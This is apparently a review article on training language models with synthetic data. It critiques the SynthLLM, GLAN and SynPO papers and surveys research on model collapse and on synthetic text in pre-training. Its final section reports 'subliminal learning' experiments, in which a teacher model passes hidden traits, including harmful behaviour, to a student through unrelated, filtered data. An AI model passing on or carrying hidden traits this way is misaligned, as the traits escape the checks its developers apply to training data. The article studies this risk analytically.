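These are good results. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the average score of a general model almost nine times its size, and scores were still rising at the largest dataset size. SynthLLM also beat OpenMathInstruct-2 with about half as many examples, although OpenMathInstruct-2 started from the training questions of MATH and GSM8K, which should help on those two tests. But the two datasets used different teacher models, and SynthLLM's specialized in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much SynthLLM's questions contributed.

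Leaked questions may have raised the scores a little. The team removed questions that matched the benchmarks, but MATH's training set contains close variants of its test problems. The Qwen report gives an example of two problems that differ only in whether a sum is divided by 8 or by 9. SynthLLM's first generator could have picked up such problems, because it copies questions from web pages.

The more elaborate generators helped less than one might expect from their design. Trained on each generator's output separately, the 3B model averaged 37.8 with the first, 39.6 with the second and 40.3 with the third, while the 1B model averaged 22.2, 21.0 and 23.4. The third generator, which uses the graph, had the highest averages, but its lead over the generators that use single documents was small, and on MATH the 3B model did slightly better with the second.

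An experiment with only 2,000 documents gives better evidence for recombining concepts. The team used the second and third generators to produce up to 150 questions per document, or 300,000 in all. For comparison, they extracted about 6,500 questions from the same documents and expanded these to 300,000 with two common methods, rephrasing the questions and adapting them to different personas. Llama 3.1 8B kept improving with more questions from the second and third generators, but levelled off with the other two methods. The comparison somewhat favours SynthLLM, because its generators used the documents while the other methods started from the extracted questions. Still, it shows that a document contains much more usable material than the questions printed in it.

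### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

SynthLLM's best-known figures are extrapolations. The paper's abstract reports that improvements level off near 300 billion tokens, that the 8B model peaks at 1 trillion and that the 3B model needs 4 trillion. These figures are about 67, 220 and 890 times the size of the largest dataset the team trained on, which had 4.5 billion tokens. The only forecast the team tested was for a doubling of the data.

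A correct forecast for one doubling is weak evidence of the curve's shape at much larger amounts of data. The table below compares two invented curves. Curve A is the example above, and curve B has *E* = 20, *B* = 92, *D*ₗ = 2.05 and β = 0.57.

| Amount of data | Error, curve A | Error, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| 8 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| 16 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
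| 32 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| 28,480 (890 times 32) | 14.1 | 20.3 |
| unlimited | 12.0 | 20.0 |

Over the first seven rows, the curves differ by at most about 0.3 points. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and such measurements can't show which curve is right. Yet at 890 times the data, the curves are six points apart, and curve B has almost reached its limit while curve A is still some way from its own. Scores at six sizes barely constrain where a four-parameter curve flattens.

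Lin and colleagues had about fifteen dataset sizes for each model, and even they warn that fitting the whole formula is sensitive when only small datasets are available. For their own forecasts, they extended only the straight part of the curve. Guo and colleagues compared a similar formula with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The formula was off by 0.45 points on average when predicting the effect of doubling the data once, and the straight line was off by 0.54. A straight line has no plateau, so predicting the effect of one doubling well is hardly evidence that a plateau exists.

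The predictions also look odd when compared across models. At 4.5 billion tokens, the 8B model leads the 3B model by 71.3% to 60.0%. The fitted curves predict that at 1 trillion tokens the 3B model would lead by 83.1% to 82.6%, and that it would keep improving after the 8B model had stopped. A smaller model seems unlikely to end up better than a larger one after the same training, so the fits probably put the 8B model's limit too low or the 3B model's too high. The finding that larger models need less data depends on the same fits.

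The predicted scores could be right, since they are about three points below the 85.9% scored by the model that wrote the answers. A student model might well approach its teacher's score, and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scores 83.6%, although its training included far more than fine-tuning. A student can also do better than its teacher. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on web text rewritten by another model, and it predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the model that did the rewriting. They also tested their scaling law with 33 times the computing power used to fit it, and the result was within 1.1% of the forecast. This shows that long extrapolations can work, but SynthLLM's have had no such test.

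### Dependence on human text

Reaching these amounts would take far more source documents or far more questions from each one. SynthLLM made about 14 examples per document. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would require about 35 million mathematical documents, and 4 trillion tokens would require more than 460 million. With the original 520,000 documents, the team would need about 950 questions from each to reach 300 billion tokens and over 12,000 to reach 4 trillion. In their experiment with 2,000 documents, they generated at most 150 questions from each.

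Guo and colleagues make a related objection. In SynthLLM's scaling curve, the number of source documents grows along with the synthetic data, so the curve doesn't show what happens when the sources run out. They fixed a set of about 2,000 questions per subject and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write increasing numbers of answers to each. Trained on one correct answer per question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.3% on their mathematics test, and with 32 it scored 38.6%. Each additional answer helped less than the one before. When the training set was large, adding new human-written questions worked better than adding answers. For the same total number of examples, adding questions that DeepSeek had derived from the existing ones worked no better than adding answers.

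This result doesn't fully apply to SynthLLM, because a web document contains more material to work from than a single question. But it suggests that the supply of human text still matters. SynthLLM eases the shortage by getting more training value out of each document, but doesn't eliminate it.

The claims about pre-training go further than the experiments. The team only fine-tuned models on mathematics, and Meta had already pre-trained those models on ordinary text. Yet the abstract presents synthetic data as a reliable alternative to human-written pre-training text. In a July 2025 article, Microsoft Research listed 300 billion, 1 trillion and 4 trillion tokens as key findings without mentioning that these figures are extrapolations. It also said that researchers were still exploring using SynthLLM for continued pre-training.

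### The group's later work

Wei's group has since turned more towards reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons before it predicts the next token of an existing text and gets a reward if the prediction is right. This is also a response to scarce data, since it aims to get more out of the same text, but it doesn't need a teacher to write answers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), first known as LLM-in-Sandbox, gives models a virtual computer and trains them there by reinforcement learning. The group's page, Microsoft Research's *General Artificial Intelligence*, includes Reinforcement Pre-Training among its highlighted works, but not GLAN, SynPO or SynthLLM.

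## The dispute over training on model-made data, 2023 to 2026

When the SynthLLM paper presented synthetic data as a reliable alternative to human text, researchers had already been arguing for two years about training on model-made data. Some argued that a model trained on another model's output learns its style but not its ability. Others warned that models trained this way would get worse with each generation. Researchers later studied how much synthetic text to use in pre-training, and whether a model can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data it generates.

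### Style and ability

In early 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered almost 90,000 public examples of ChatGPT's output and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

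Tests with fixed answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, whose questions cover facts found in Wikipedia, training on this broad mixture lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 17 to 10 and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and they learned to use lists where ChatGPT did. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the errors.

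Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on them raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would require a better base model or a far larger and more varied dataset.

GLAN used roughly 100 times as many examples as the broad imitation models of 2023, and a stronger base model. It made large gains in mathematics and on the programming test HumanEval, where those models had made no progress. HumanEval checks whether code works, so a confident tone can't raise the score. GLAN therefore answers the objection for mathematics and programming, but not for factual knowledge, since its MMLU score barely moved. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches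 it to draw on that knowledge.

SynthLLM resembles the narrow imitation that worked, because it covers one subject and uses a specialized teacher. SynPO is the most open to criticism of the three, because its main gains are in win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which suggests that style can influence a model's ratings too.

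### How collapse works

The second objection, model collapse, became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which circulated in 2023 before appearing in *Nature*.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one text in a thousand mentions a certain dialect, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 texts, the chance that none of them mentions the dialect is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those texts gives the dialect a probability of zero, so it can't come back. If each new model trains on 1,000 texts from the one before, the chance that the dialect has vanished is about 73% after five generations. Common subjects last much longer, so the output loses its rare cases first and then narrows further. The loss can be worse if a model is too simple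 to represent the data or if training settles on a poor fit.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it read each passage of 64 tokens and write the next 64, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, went from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, the damage was minor.

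They also tested whether repetitive text was to blame by penalizing repetition as the models generated text, and perplexity doubled. This suggests that repetition is more a symptom of collapse than a cause. SynPO removes repetitive text to guard against collapse, but the comparison is loose because it discards finished answers and doesn't change how the model generates them.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

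In most of these experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the internet when new text arrives. They trained sequences of small language models, with up to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

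They explain the difference with linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The first model is fitted to *T* noisy data points with *d* input variables and noise variance σ². It then labels the data for the second model, with fresh noise, and so on. After *n* generations, the expected test error is

replacing: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

adding: σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

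Every generation contributes its full noise when new data replace the old, but when data accumulate, the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they arrive, so their noise shifts the fitted model by 1/*i* as much. Because the error is measured as a square, their contribution to it shrinks to 1/*i*². These terms add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's. The middle column shows a case from a footnote by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In this case, each generation's dataset is as large as under accumulation but comes entirely from the latest model, and the terms of the sum are 1/*i*.

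| Generation | Replacing | All new, but growing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept. This matches the language experiments, in which models trained on growing but wholly synthetic datasets still got worse.

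This result has two limitations. In a further experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in the language experiment also came from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The language experiment therefore shows that a fixed original dataset protects later models, but it provides little evidence on whether people need to have written that dataset.

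### Later work on collapse

The most serious challenge to mixing came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They showed, again for regression, that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping. This rules out perfect learning from a fixed mixture of this kind, but small shares of synthetic data do little damage. With very large datasets, the remaining error is about *p*² times a constant, where *p* is the synthetic share and the constant measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real pattern. The remaining error is therefore about 0.01% of what it would be with synthetic data alone when the synthetic share is 1%, and about 9% when the share is 30%.

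Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can degrade more, unless they are large enough to fit every training example. They backed up the theory with experiments on GPT-2 models trained on short stories.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. By their reading, the error in the OPT-125m experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That counts as collapse if the term means that models start to produce text no human would write, but not if it means that error grows without limit. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper, so this isn't a neutral verdict, but they accept that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

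Theory from 2026 has mostly confirmed the contrast between replacing data and adding to it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that decline is unlimited when data is replaced but limited when new data is added. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model with equal amounts of new data each round, that the error under accumulation still eventually rises every round, towards a ceiling of at most 2.64 times its starting value.

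Most of this dispute does not apply to GLAN or SynthLLM, because each trains a single generation of student models, which do not write training data for another. Rare cases can still be lost in that one generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and by that definition one generation could be enough to cause it. Neither GLAN nor SynthLLM tests for this, which would require millions of comparable questions and answers written by people.

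SynPO's design is close to accumulation. Over four rounds, it keeps every round's pairs in the pool and trains the initial model afresh each time, so damage to one round's model doesn't carry over directly to the next. Damage can still enter through the answers, because the latest model writes the drafts that the improver corrects. The 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers act as the fixed original dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also combines restarts with a growing pool, and adds a strong labeller that supplies a verified answer to each new question. SynPO's rising win rates show no general decline over four rounds, but they wouldn't reveal the early stage of collapse, in which rare kinds of answer disappear while the average stays high.

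### How much synthetic text helps in pre-training

Wei's three papers are about fine-tuning. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of synthetic text in pre-training. The team trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of data. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used Mistral 7B to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords. They judged the models by how well they predicted text from 15 collections of human writing.

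| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | no faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | same error reached 5 to 10 times faster with larger amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Text rewritten by Llama 3 8B was better training data than text rewritten by the 3-billion-parameter version. Text from the 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8B model's, and in the Wikipedia style it was worse.

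Kang and colleagues call their evidence on collapse mixed. Rewritten text showed no sign of collapse, which counts against the idea that any share of synthetic data must do harm. Synthetic textbooks did show the predicted pattern. But these results cover only one generation, so they don't test the repeated training that Shumailov and colleagues studied.

The speed-up is large, though it may partly reflect a weak baseline. The web text was unfiltered, and rewriting a messy page in the style of an encyclopedia also cleans it, so ordinary filtering might have achieved some of the same gain. The team's forecasts need the same caution as SynthLLM's. They fitted their curves to data up to 100 billion tokens, checked them at 200 billion, and then extended them to 8 trillion. The average error in the check was low, at 0.41%, but the check covered only one doubling of the data.

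A second pre-training study, *BeyondWeb* (2025), also rewrites web pages and reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web text. Its authors work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a speed-up of similar size, which makes the result more believable. Roberts and colleagues' 2026 results with rewritten web text also lend it some support.

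These findings favour SynthLLM's approach over GLAN's for producing pre-training data. SynthLLM starts from web documents, as rewriting does, while GLAN starts from a list of subjects, much as the textbooks started from keywords. GLAN's own results are consistent with this, because Mistral 7B had learned from natural text before it was trained on GLAN's homework questions.

They also weaken the claim that synthetic data could replace human text. If 30% of the training data is synthetic, the other 70% must still be human text. At that ratio, the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public human text would allow a training set of about 430 trillion tokens, 43% more. The greater benefit is that a model learns more from each token.

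### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A surprising objection came in 2025, after all three of Wei's papers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, which they call subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

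Teacher models also passed on harmful traits. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to cause bad behaviour in unrelated conversations, and had it solve grade-school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of bad intent. A student model trained on these solutions gave harmful replies to neutral questions about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. This experiment is the closest to Wei's work, since GLAN and SynthLLM both train on worked solutions. It also shows that checking answers for correctness wouldn't stop harmful traits from passing to the student.

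The effect depends on the two models having the same or a very similar starting point. Of the OpenAI models the team tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and these two reportedly share their initial parameters.

A simplified version of the team's proof shows why this matters. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small parameter changes. Since the student starts where the teacher started, their outputs differ by about *J*δ. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap of this movement with the teacher's own change is

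δ · *J*ᵀ*J*δ = ‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0.

The square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs no longer differ by *J*δ and the argument fails. The proof covers one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after a full round of training.

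It is unclear how common the effect is in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. In their tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. The share was 12.9% when they left out the system prompt (the standing instruction) that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. They couldn't check the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues had found it most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

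A search for one trait can also miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that students often moved towards a related colour as well as, or instead of, the teacher's.

The risk of hidden transfer looks low for GLAN and SynthLLM because their teacher and student models came from different families. The students could still pick up traits from the visible text, which can be beneficial. The imitation models of 2023, for example, became less toxic as they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests.

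SynPO does meet the condition, because the improver that writes its chosen answers is a copy of the model being trained. The concern is any trait the improver picked up from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, since the student already has the initial model's traits. Traits could also pass through the choice of winning answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a judge's preferences alone can pass on a trait between copies of one model, though not consistently. SynPO's scorer for Llama 3 was built on Llama 3. None of Wei's three papers seems to test for hidden transfer.
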